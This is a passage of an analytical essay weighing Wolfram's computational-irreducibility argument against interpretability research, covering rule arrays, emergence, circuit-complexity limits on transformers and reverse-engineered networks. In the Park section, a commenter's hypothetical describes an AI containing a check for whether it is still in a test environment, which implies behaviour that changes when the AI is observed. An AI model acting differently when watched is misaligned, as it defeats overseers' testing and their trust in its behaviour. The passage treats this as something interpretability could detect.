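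So on these tasks, the understandable designs needed more cells but were just as accurate. If engineers can use only a certain number of cells, the extra size reduces what they can build, because bigger designs leave room for fewer functions. But that is a trade-off, while Wolfram's conclusion is closer to a claim of impossibility. Functions with only eight possible inputs are also weak evidence of how the number of extra cells grows on harder tasks.

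Wolfram later studied a much larger collection of designs from the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which enthusiasts have been building and searching for useful patterns since 1970. His 2025 *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life* measures how far such patterns divide into parts that operate independently. Early patterns that repeat every 16 steps had many independent parts. The number fell as people found smaller patterns with the same period, and the last one he shows has none. He explains that people who build by hand need separate parts to understand what they are doing, but a search does not require them.

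The same history contains evidence that the extra size an understandable design needs is not fixed. In 2014 someone built a pattern that travels 31 cells every 240 steps and occupies a rectangle of 934,852 by 290,482 cells. By 2025 others had reduced this to 11,974 by 45,755, and the pattern still consisted of parts that work in an understandable way. Wolfram has no doubt that a much smaller one exists, but nobody knows how to find it efficiently. Construction has also produced patterns that searching had not found. In the mid-1990s nobody had a repeating pattern for most periods between 61 and 70. In 1996 enthusiasts worked out how to build one for any sufficiently long period by sending a signal round a loop of the right length, using only components that had been known for two decades.

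However, people designed those patterns, and the premise about reducible substitutes concerns what training can find. In the most relevant experiment, instead of making random switches, Wolfram tested every possible switch at each step and made the one that helped most. This is slow, because an array of n by n cells has n² possible switches, and testing each one means recomputing about n² cells. But when he started from a uniform array on the lifetime task, the method found what he calls a very "mechanical" solution.

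An array that starts with And everywhere shows how this could happen. A single black cell has two cells below it, each with one black parent and one white parent. The And rule makes both white, so the pattern dies immediately. Switching one of the two to Xor makes it black and extends the pattern's life by a step, and the same switch in the next row adds another. About thirty switches are enough for a lifetime of 30 steps, compared with the 780 switches that the random procedure kept in its run. A single black cell moves down the resulting path of Xor cells, and the pattern dies at the end of the path.

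So training can find a reducible solution, at least on an easy task with a suitable starting point and method. The method never found a satisfactory solution for the step-like function. From almost any starting array, it soon reached a point where no single switch improved the result. Random changes, which can move between equally good arrays, did find a satisfactory solution. This is the best evidence in the essay for Wolfram's view that random search succeeds where systematic search gets stuck. But it comes from one function and one rather rigid method, and he acknowledges that the method ignores combinations of switches.

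The loss in Wolfram's training runs measured only whether the pattern died on time or the answers were right, not whether the result was understandable. The experiments therefore show what training does when understandability isn't required. To test his conclusion directly, someone would have to add that requirement and see whether training then fails.

Two of Wolfram's variations come close to this, although he introduced them for other reasons. In one, all the cells in a row had to share a rule, so a list with one word per row describes the whole array. Random changes still produced an And and Xor array with a lifetime of 30. One solution is simple enough to check on paper. Thirty rows of Xor turn a single black cell into the Pascal's triangle pattern of rule 90. In row 30, as in every even-numbered row, no two black cells are adjacent, so a single row of And then makes everything white.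 In the other variation, all the cells in a column had to share a rule. This restriction seems to be too severe for the tasks he considered, and he had tried such a system in 1985 without success. Whether restricting the form of a learned system harms its capabilities evidently depends on the restriction.

Wolfram also doesn't prove that the arrays are irreducible. For the three-input functions, an eight-line table predicts every output without running the array. The lifetime of a successful 50-step array is also known in advance, since training stopped when it reached 50. If these arrays are irreducible, the irreducibility must be in the intermediate states of the cells or in how larger arrays respond to inputs outside their training. Definitions of irreducibility usually describe how the work of predicting a process grows as it runs longer, but an array with a fixed number of rows can't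 run longer. Wolfram would have to specify a family of ever larger trained arrays before anyone could prove or refute the claim.

### Two responses

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, describes Wolfram's argument as a similar intuition but uses a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion. Cheng argues that a set of readable rules that completely described a language model's behaviour would amount to an expert system. Engineers wrote expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. These programs were far weaker than language models, so Cheng infers that no such set of rules can exist, and that a model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules can't capture.

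The argument is weakest where it generalizes from the expert systems people managed to write to every set of rules that could be written. Specialists may be unable to put what they know into words, but researchers can take a working network apart and test it, which nobody could do with a specialist in the 1980s. Cheng replies that the obstacle is one of principle, because skill consists of many interdependent continuous quantities and rules are discrete. Wolfram's experiments count against this explanation, because his rule arrays contain nothing continuous and he still couldn't find a mechanism in most of them. Cheng does think partial explanations are useful for narrowing the most dangerous blind spots and for learning what causes what in parts of a model.

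*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) criticises irreducibility in general and doesn't discuss machine learning experiments. It calls Wolfram's message misleading, arguing that whether something looks unpredictable depends on the level of description. The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, yet pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple law pV = nRT. On this view, irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the right variables.

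Wolfram would accept the example, since he uses gases himself to illustrate pockets of reducibility. The gas law is useful because people usually care about pressure and hardly ever about where a particular molecule is. But with a trained network, they often want to explain a particular output, such as a decision to refuse one applicant a loan, and an average over the whole network would be little help with that. Still, the objection shows that anyone who calls a system irreducible should specify which properties they mean.

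### How Wolfram's position has changed

Wolfram gave pockets of reducibility a much larger role in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025). When researchers record the activity inside a network for many inputs, the recordings often form clusters. He describes these clusters as "emergent concepts" that the network has discovered, and identifies them with pockets of reducibility. A present-day network can easily contain millions of them, most with no name in any human language. He leaves open whether they would be useful outside their place in the network or are merely accidents of how it compresses information.

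He also writes there that what brains and neural networks do seems "distinctly weaker" than computation in general. Both have a fixed number of neurons and little working memory, and both succeed largely by exploiting regularities in the world. He still thinks the irreducible computation inside them matters, but his emphasis has changed considerably since 2024, when he described training as picking out pieces of complexity that happened to work. If a network contains millions of reducible parts, people might understand much of it after inventing words for those parts, even if no overall explanation exists.

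His statements in 2026 are harder to place on one side. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, published in July, Wolfram describes training as assembling "lumps of irreducible computation" and says the result is "with overwhelming probability" not an understandable mechanism. That is firmer than anything in the 2024 essay, but it is about what training ordinarily produces, and he reports no new experiment on what would happen under a constraint. In September, Wolfram (2026) wrote in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* that language models contain something like a representation of the ideas in millions of mathematical works, in a way that "we don't yet scientifically understand". The word "yet" suggests he doesn't regard the matter as closed.

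The July essay also helps to reconcile Wolfram's views with AI's recent successes in mathematics. In 2024 he named mathematics as a field whose problems are often irreducible and therefore hard for machine learning. He now emphasises that mathematicians mostly choose questions that lie in pockets of reducibility, which is why they can expect proofs of manageable length. If so, an AI system could be very good at finding such proofs and still be unable to predict a distant cell of rule 30.

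Wolfram's main addition in July is an argument about reliability. He reasons that people would hardly need to run a program they fully understood, because they could write down its answers directly. A program worth running must therefore contain something its users can't foresee, and a program that contains anything unforeseeable tends to contain a lot of it. He concludes that trained networks can always do something unexpected, and compares them to trained wild animals.

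To show how easily testing can miss a fault, Wolfram examined very small Turing machines that seem to add one to a number. One machine with four internal states gives the right answer for every number up to 62, but returns 72 when given 63.

Another of his examples, a three-colour cellular automaton that starts with a block of n coloured cells and is supposed to finish with 2n, supports the opposite conclusion. Its patterns look disorderly, and the time they take to settle, roughly 9n steps, fluctuates seemingly at random. Wolfram nevertheless proves that it always doubles its input. A white boundary surrounds the disorderly region and either stays still or moves left, so the region can't grow. Inside the boundary only two colours occur, and they follow the two-colour rule 122. The pattern could go on forever only if the boundary stopped moving, which would require one of the two colours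 to die out inside it. Under rule 122 that colour never dies out once it is present, so the boundary keeps shrinking the region until it disappears. The proof establishes the output for every n without running the automaton, but not what its cells will look like halfway through.

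## Whether understanding a system requires a shortcut to its behaviour

Wolfram's first premise is that people can understand a system only if its computation is reducible. This is true almost by definition if understanding a system means being able to predict its behaviour without running it, since such a prediction is a shortcut. The premise is much less obvious if understanding means being able to read the whole system, identify which parts cause which behaviour, or check that it meets a specification.

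### Short rules and long tables

In the Game of Life, a living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Knowing this short rule gives almost no idea of what a pattern will do. The R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, grows irregularly and throws off gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau reports that it settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells, and that nobody knows how to find this out except by running it.

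A lookup table is the reverse case. Suppose a lender asks thirty yes-or-no questions and keeps a table with one line for every possible set of answers, or 1,073,741,824 lines. A clerk can look up any decision at once, so the computation could hardly be shorter. But reading the whole table at one line a second would take 34 years, and if the lender had filled it in by tossing coins, the reader would almost certainly find no pattern.

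Wolfram claims that understanding a system requires reducibility, not that reducibility is enough, so the table is consistent with his claim. The Game of Life counts against it if reading a system's complete rule is a way of understanding the system.

### Explanation as compression

Wolfram denies that following the steps amounts to understanding, and there is a good case for his view. Cell 8 in row 1000 of rule 90 is black because 8 is one of the powers of two that add up to 1000. This explains the colour and saves computing the rows above. The only known way to account for the colour of the centre cell in row 1000 of rule 30 is to list roughly a million updates. Each update is easy to follow, but the list hardly explains anything. If an explanation must be much shorter than the process it explains, a process without shortcuts may not have one.

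Bedau starts from a similar idea in his account of emergence, in which large-scale behaviour seems independent of the small parts producing it. He calls a large-scale state weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's small-scale rule and external conditions, "but only by simulation". This doesn't depend on human limitations, because a being that calculated at enormous speed would still have to simulate. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, also defines emergence by the incompressibility of a simulation, and regards this as an objective fact about the process. Bedau adds that derivations by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to understand how they work.

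"Compression" can mean reducing the number of steps needed to compute a state or the length of its description. Rule 30 seems to allow short descriptions of its states but no way to compute them in fewer steps. Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that Bedau's condition is incomplete, and that a weakly emergent state must also be algorithmically compressible. On that account, a state can have a short description even though nobody can derive it without simulating the system.

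Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to people who don't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, such as the steps that justify its result. The process is essentially opaque to people who, by their nature, can't know all of those elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. He also argues that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact formula to replace a simulation, which supports Wolfram's link between shortcuts and understanding.

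But an example that Humphreys takes from the physicist Steven Weinberg suggests a different obstacle. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Producing the tape faster wouldn't help, because the reader would still need concepts to pick out what matters in it.

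### Opaque training

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, apply ideas from the study of complex systems to the training of neural networks. Researchers have full access to the training algorithm, the data and every weight, yet often can't tell in advance even roughly how training will go. Stein and Raidl give three reasons:

- Training is sensitive to how the starting weights are chosen. In one image-classification experiment, a network failed to converge with one random distribution of starting weights but succeeded with another that differed in a single parameter.
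- Training involves feedback, since each weight's next change depends on the other weights and then affects how they change.
- Training is sensitive to the data. In another experiment, an imperceptible alteration to one training image flipped the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". By this they mean that engineers couldn't remove them without fundamentally changing how networks learn, which is different from Wolfram's claim that a computation has no shortcut. One of their own illustrations shows the difference. The logistic map, a simple model of population growth, repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51 gives about 0.530 after ten steps, while starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996. Yet, as with the repeated doubling of a number's binary digits, there is a shortcut to any step:

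$$x_n = \sin^2\!\left(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right).$$

It works because 4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) equals sin²(2θ), so each step simply doubles the angle.

Opaque training also doesn't have to produce an opaque model. A random search might arrive at a five-line scorecard that a lender could read without knowing why the search ended there. Stein and Raidl suspect that research on reducing opacity may be "a pipe dream", but they exempt algorithms that people build to be interpretable from the outset, which could include such a scorecard.

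### Understanding without prediction

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. Someone can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

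Rule 30 seems to be transparent in all three of Creel's senses. Its algorithm is known, its code is a line long, and anyone can inspect every cell of every run. Creel acknowledges that people may be unable to predict an irreducible computation without completing it, but doesn't make prediction one of the three kinds of transparency.

A trained image classifier has nearly the opposite problem. It computes its answer in a single forward pass, which is usually quick, but people lack a description of the algorithm it learned. Creel points out that someone could trace an image through thousands of neurons and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each neuron contributed. This seems to be a serious difficulty for Wolfram's premise, because a method that produced the same answers ten times faster could still leave people without that description.

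Bedau describes research that explains a system without a shortcut to its detailed behaviour. The physicist Norman Packard built a simulated world in which agents search for food, reproduce and pass on genes that control how they respond to their surroundings. Mutation helps the population find new strategies, but too much destroys the good ones. Experiments with fixed mutation rates suggested that the best balance lay near the transition from an orderly to a disorderly gene pool, at rates of roughly 0.001 to 0.01.

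Bedau and a colleague then gave each agent a gene for its own mutation rate. If the explanation was right, evolution should push the rates towards the transition, and it generally did. They also tested the explanation by scrambling every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333 of one run, so that the population had nothing useful to preserve and much to discover. Food-gathering efficiency fell, the average mutation rate rose sharply, and both later returned to their earlier levels. Bedau holds that nobody can derive these dynamics without simulation, yet the explanation identified a cause and correctly predicted the direction of its effect.

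### Park's argument against interpretability research

In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter S. Park used irreducibility to argue against relying on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts compute. He was concerned with how artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can, would behave in circumstances unlike its training. He compared such an AI and its environment to an ecosystem. The ecologists he quoted considered ecosystems irreducible because they are complex, can develop new kinds of states, and depend on features nobody can list beforehand. If the comparison holds, the most efficient way to predict what an AI agent will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment.

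Park cited the Human Brain Project as a cautionary example. It was a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from neurons upwards, and almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it. He attributed its failure to irreducibility. He had more confidence in coarse-grained models, such as Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. If males become scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren until the numbers even out. Park considered such precise successes rare and narrow in scope.

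The ecologists' own account makes it harder to turn this into an argument about understanding, because they say that the behaviour of complex ecosystems "can often be readily deconstructed and explained in hindsight", even though this may not help with forecasts. Park also grants that detailed causal understanding of a large network may be possible with enough time and computation. His argument is mainly about whether researchers could get useful predictions quickly enough.

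Several readers replied that useful predictions can be much less detailed than a full simulation. A commenter whom Park addresses as Erik gave the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Nobody can say which chess moves it will make without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a part of an AI that checks whether it is still in a test environment, and see how the AI's behaviour changes when they alter the result of that check. Erik called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out.

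Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument proved too much. People make many useful predictions about each other from goals, habits and knowledge, without simulating neurons. Park agreed completely, and said his main point was that it is hard to identify someone's intentions even with access to their brain. That may be true, but this is a difficulty of measurement and interpretation that would exist even if the brain's computations had shortcuts.

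Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, argued that this difficulty is much smaller for networks. Researchers know a network's exact wiring, learning algorithm and training data. They can read every weight and activation, alter any of them precisely, and repeat the experiment on identical copies. A neuroscientist may train mice for months and then record only a tiny fraction of the relevant activity. Beren also thought the brain project might have failed because of ordinary mismanagement and excessive ambition. Park expected easier access to speed up research only moderately, because it wouldn't remove the irreducibility, but he didn't estimate how much of it there is.

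Another commenter objected to treating reducibility as a yes-or-no property, because predictability is a matter of degree. Outside familiar conditions, coarse models work poorly in ecology but rather well in chemistry, and the commenter thought it was too early to say which field interpretability would resemble. The criticism also applies to Wolfram, because calling a system irreducible leaves largely open how much someone could learn from a tenth or a thousandth of the work needed to run it.

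A defender of Park stressed that an AI might cause harm through long chains of interaction with the world, which nobody could read from its internal parts. This is a good reason not to rely on interpretability alone. But the argument concerns the AI together with its environment, so it doesn't show that the network itself is impossible to understand.

Park came closest to Wolfram's conclusion when he answered Beren's suggestion that people might design an AI's architecture by hand, with separate parts for planning and for judging outcomes. He agreed that this would make the AI's behaviour easier to predict. But he guessed, without offering measurements, that designers would have to simplify so much that the system would probably no longer have general intelligence.

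### Checking a proof that nobody yet understands

A result can be checked long before anyone understands it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

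The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop and use Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the library's formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that Alpöge's code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. A second checking program, written independently of Lean's own, found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

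Understanding the proof is taking longer. By November 22 Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, but it doesn't prove any of them outright and relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

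A proof isn't a running process, so this case doesn't test Wolfram's premise directly. But like the certified loan network, the proof meets an exact specification even though nobody can read it as a whole. Here the computer established that the proof meets it by going through every step, with no shortcut.

The first proof was also far longer than it had to be, so its length was a poor measure of the argument's complexity. Within five days, on November 25, a version more than 200 times shorter appeared, and Rubinstein reports that checks confirmed it too. The shorter version has 76,000 lines, which would still fill 1,900 pages at 40 lines to a page.

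### Causes, and shortcuts to single properties

The premise is partly right about causes. Suppose someone changes one cell in the starting row of rule 30. In the rule's formula, p + q + r + qr, the left neighbour p appears only as a separate term, so changing p always changes the result. The cell n places to the right in row n therefore always changes, whatever the other cells are. To the left, the change spreads to the next cell only if that cell was white. How far it spreads depends on details that, as far as anyone knows, can be found only by running the rule.

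Anyone can find the remaining effects by running the rule twice, with and without the change, so tracing causes afterwards doesn't require a shortcut. Madsen and colleagues' test is stricter because it requires predicting the size of an effect before making the change. Passing it with less work than a second run requires a shortcut to that effect, but not to the rest of the system's behaviour.

Wolfram's premise is more plausible if it applies to one property at a time, so that people need a shortcut to a particular property to foresee that a system will have it. His own proof that a disorderly three-colour automaton always doubles its input is such a shortcut.

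But this version is too weak to support Wolfram's conclusion. It fully covers only predicting a system's behaviour without running it, and it covers causes only when people want to know effects in advance. It doesn't cover reading a system's rules or checking a specification by going through every step. A network could be irreducible as a whole and still have shortcuts to the properties its users care about. To argue that the network must remain opaque to them, Wolfram would have to show that those properties have no shortcuts.

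## Whether trained networks rely on irreducible computation

Wolfram's second premise is that training finds and uses irreducible computations. He bases this largely on how his randomly trained rule arrays looked. Ordinary networks have continuous weights and learn by a different method, and researchers have reverse-engineered a few small ones almost completely.

A single forward pass has a fixed number of steps, like a rule array with a fixed number of rows. A network with 100 layers does 100 rounds of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard. To apply the definition of irreducibility, we need a quantity that can grow, such as the length of the input, the length of the text a model generates, or the number of runs needed to learn something about the network. For instance, people usually measure a network's accuracy by running it on thousands of examples, so a faster way to get that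 figure would be a shortcut to one of the network's properties.

Messy weights are not enough to show irreducibility, because a network could compute something simple in a messy way.

### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theorists model computation in a fixed number of rounds with Boolean circuits, which are different from the circuits that interpretability researchers trace inside networks. A Boolean circuit passes zeros and ones through logic gates from input to output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer and a size that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ circuits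 can add up a long list of numbers, multiply and sort.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that transformers belong to this class if the length of the numbers inside them is proportional to log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that the step that turns tokens into numbers, attention, the activation step and the output step all have constant-depth circuits, so a fixed number of layers does too. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to numbers far longer than is practical.

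Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the choice to design transformers to process all tokens in parallel, which makes training at huge scale practical. They expect any other architecture that scales as well to have similar restrictions.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times, and a model has to output each cup's final position. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) lists problems of this kind as candidates for lying outside TC⁰ but inside NC¹, a class of problems that circuits of depth proportional to log n can solve. Such a circuit combines each pair of neighbouring rearrangements into one. If there are 1,024 rearrangements, the first round leaves 512, the next leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one.

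A network with 100 layers is deep enough for ten rounds, so the limit may hardly matter for inputs of ordinary length. Rule 110 is harder because nobody knows how to combine its steps with so little computation. A layer could advance the pattern by ten rows by looking up each new cell from the 21 cells it depends on, but the table would need 2²¹ entries, or about two million. At that rate, 100 layers would reach only row 1,000. Because predicting rule 110 is P-complete, most complexity theorists would expect that no transformer can predict n rows in one pass for every n.

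Language models get around the limit on sequential steps by writing. Each token they generate becomes input to the next pass, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can do a million steps in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem in P if it can write enough intermediate steps. A recurrent network instead carries an internal state from one token to the next and updates it each time, so its depth grows with the length of the input. In a standard transformer, though, any chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers has to pass through a generated token.

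### What the 2026 results settled

Transformers provably lie in TC⁰, but nobody has proved that they can't track the cups. That would follow if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as is widely believed. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) reports that nobody has an explicit lower bound for TC⁰ circuits deeper than a small constant. It also shows that progress is hard, because even a weak result on how depth helps ReLU networks would settle a long-standing open problem about Boolean circuits. Such a result would prove that, with weights of limited precision, deeper networks can answer some explicit yes-or-no question that shallower ones of reasonable size can't.

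AI systems solved many problems in complexity theory later in the year, but apparently did not separate TC⁰ from NC¹. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) judged that none brought P versus NP closer to being solved. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of that release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles mentions a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹.

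In November, Anthropic proved a separation known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. Any circuit that computes the permanent of an n-by-n matrix using only addition and multiplication must have at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

gates, which grows faster than any power of n. But circuits limited to arithmetic may be much weaker than Boolean ones. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result doesn't imply the corresponding Boolean separation or supply a technique for separating the traditional classes.

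An OpenAI paper from the same day contains a result that does apply to Boolean circuits. According to Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026), it implies that checking whether all n items in a list are different takes a number of gates that grows as n times a power of log n. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the underlying Lean proof and added a formal proof of the step to Boolean circuits. This bound can't separate TC⁰ from any other complexity class, because a shallow circuit can solve the problem by comparing every pair at once. A separation would need a bound that grows faster than every power of n, on a problem that is hard for shallow circuits.

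Experts disagree about how soon such bounds will come. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he writes that a proof would have to show, among much else, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on some problem. He adds that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

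The depth limit matters for Wolfram's premise because it means a single pass is unlikely to run a long irreducible process. But the limit doesn't make the pass understandable, since even the lender's lookup table of a billion coin tosses would need almost no depth.

### Networks that add with waves

The best evidence that training can find an orderly mechanism comes from modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network saw about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but much later in training it began to get the rest right too.

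Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places numbers around circles. One such circle can be pictured as a dial with 113 marks, where each number n sits at mark 14n, wrapping around as needed. The number 50 is at mark 22, because 14 × 50 = 700, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 113. The number 80 is at mark 103. Adding the two positions gives 125, which wraps around to mark 12, the position of 17. The correct answer is 17, because 50 + 80 = 130 = 113 + 17.

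The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using the identity

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

One dial isn't reliable enough. The number 25 sits at mark 11, right beside the correct answer, and would score 0.998 against 1 for 17. The network therefore uses five dials, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 as their multipliers, and gives each candidate answer c a score of roughly

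$$\sum_{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

If all five waves count equally, 17 scores 5 because every cosine equals 1, while 25 now scores only about 1.4 and 18 about −2. Sums of these waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing the waves from the output ruined the network's performance, while removing everything else did no harm.

This differs sharply from most of Wolfram's rule arrays, which solved easy tasks in ways he couldn't explain. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes to the architecture or the starting weights led to different mechanisms, and that some networks ran several at once. One of these, the pizza algorithm, averages two positions instead of adding the angles. The average of marks 22 and 103 points towards mark 6. The numbers 61 and 69 also add up to 130, but they sit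 at marks 63 and 62, so their average points the opposite way, to mark 62.5. Both averages lie on the same line through the centre of the dial, and the network works out the answer from that line. Two numbers on opposite sides of the dial average to a point near the centre, which gives little information, so the network needs other dials for those pairs.

Although this task is very small, researchers were still revising both accounts two years after the first one appeared. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, observed that earlier work had left the layer of ReLU neurons largely unexplained. In networks that use the pizza algorithm, they found that each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and that the total gives the required wave. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering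 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the apparently different mechanisms are versions of one abstract algorithm.

Modular addition is also a favourable case, because it has a short exact solution and the people studying the network already knew the trigonometry involved. The experiments show that training doesn't always produce disordered computation, but we can't infer from them what it produces on tasks for which nobody knows a simple method.

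### A bias towards simple functions

Broader evidence comes from studying which functions networks tend to compute. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. When the weights were repeatedly drawn at random, some simple functions appeared again and again. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, repeated random draws would practically never produce the same function twice.

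They explain this with an upper limit on the probability of a function f,

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a is 1, every extra bit in the shortest description halves the limit. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they estimated it by how well a compression method shortens the list of 128 outputs.

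In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias towards simplicity helps networks learn. They increased the spread of the starting weights, which moved networks into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This weakened the bias, and the networks then did worse at predicting unseen outputs of simple functions. The researchers conclude that the ordinary bias almost exactly offsets the far greater number of complex functions.

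Low Kolmogorov complexity does not imply reducibility, since rule 30's centre column has a very short program but no known shortcut. The experiments, however, measure complexity by compression, which would find no pattern in the column and rate it as complex. The bias is therefore against outputs that look random, including those of processes like rule 30. But this bias concerns only the mapping from inputs to outputs, so a network can still compute a simple function through a disorderly series of internal steps.

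Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, also searches differently from Wolfram's random changes. It calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss and adjusts all the weights at once. This works because small changes in the weights mostly have small, predictable effects. Wolfram's explanation of why his own training succeeded was nearly the opposite, since it relied on single switches having practically random effects.

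But the search method may matter less than what it searches. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared gradient descent with drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training data. The two methods had similar probabilities of arriving at particular functions. If that holds widely, the bias comes mainly from how networks turn weights into functions. Wolfram's arrays may have ended up disorderly because rules 4 and 146, or And and Xor, are less likely to produce simple results than layers of neurons are.

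### Tiny networks that resist explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, in January 2026 as a challenge to interpretability researchers. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The family that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and update a small internal state.

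| Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of hand-built network | ARC's understanding of trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% | full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less full |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | partial |

The hand-built network for two numbers has only two neurons, so it can be followed on paper. After the first number, one neuron holds that number's positive part and the other holds its negative part. After the second number, one neuron holds how far the second exceeds the first and the other holds how far the first exceeds the second, with zero in place of any negative value. If the sequence is 3, 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0, and then 2 and 0. The output scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3. The trained version does almost the same thing, but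 two of its coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000, which accounts for its error rate of about 1 in 13,000.

ARC has an unusually strict standard for explanation, which requires estimating a network's accuracy from the structure of its weights, without testing it on examples. For the network with ten parameters, a handful of operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of test runs to match. ARC also counts, in bits, the surprising facts an explanation depends on. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights used 14 bits, comparing coefficients used 4, and noticing the near-equality used about 22. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly no more than training had to put into the network, so ARC regards the network as fully understood.

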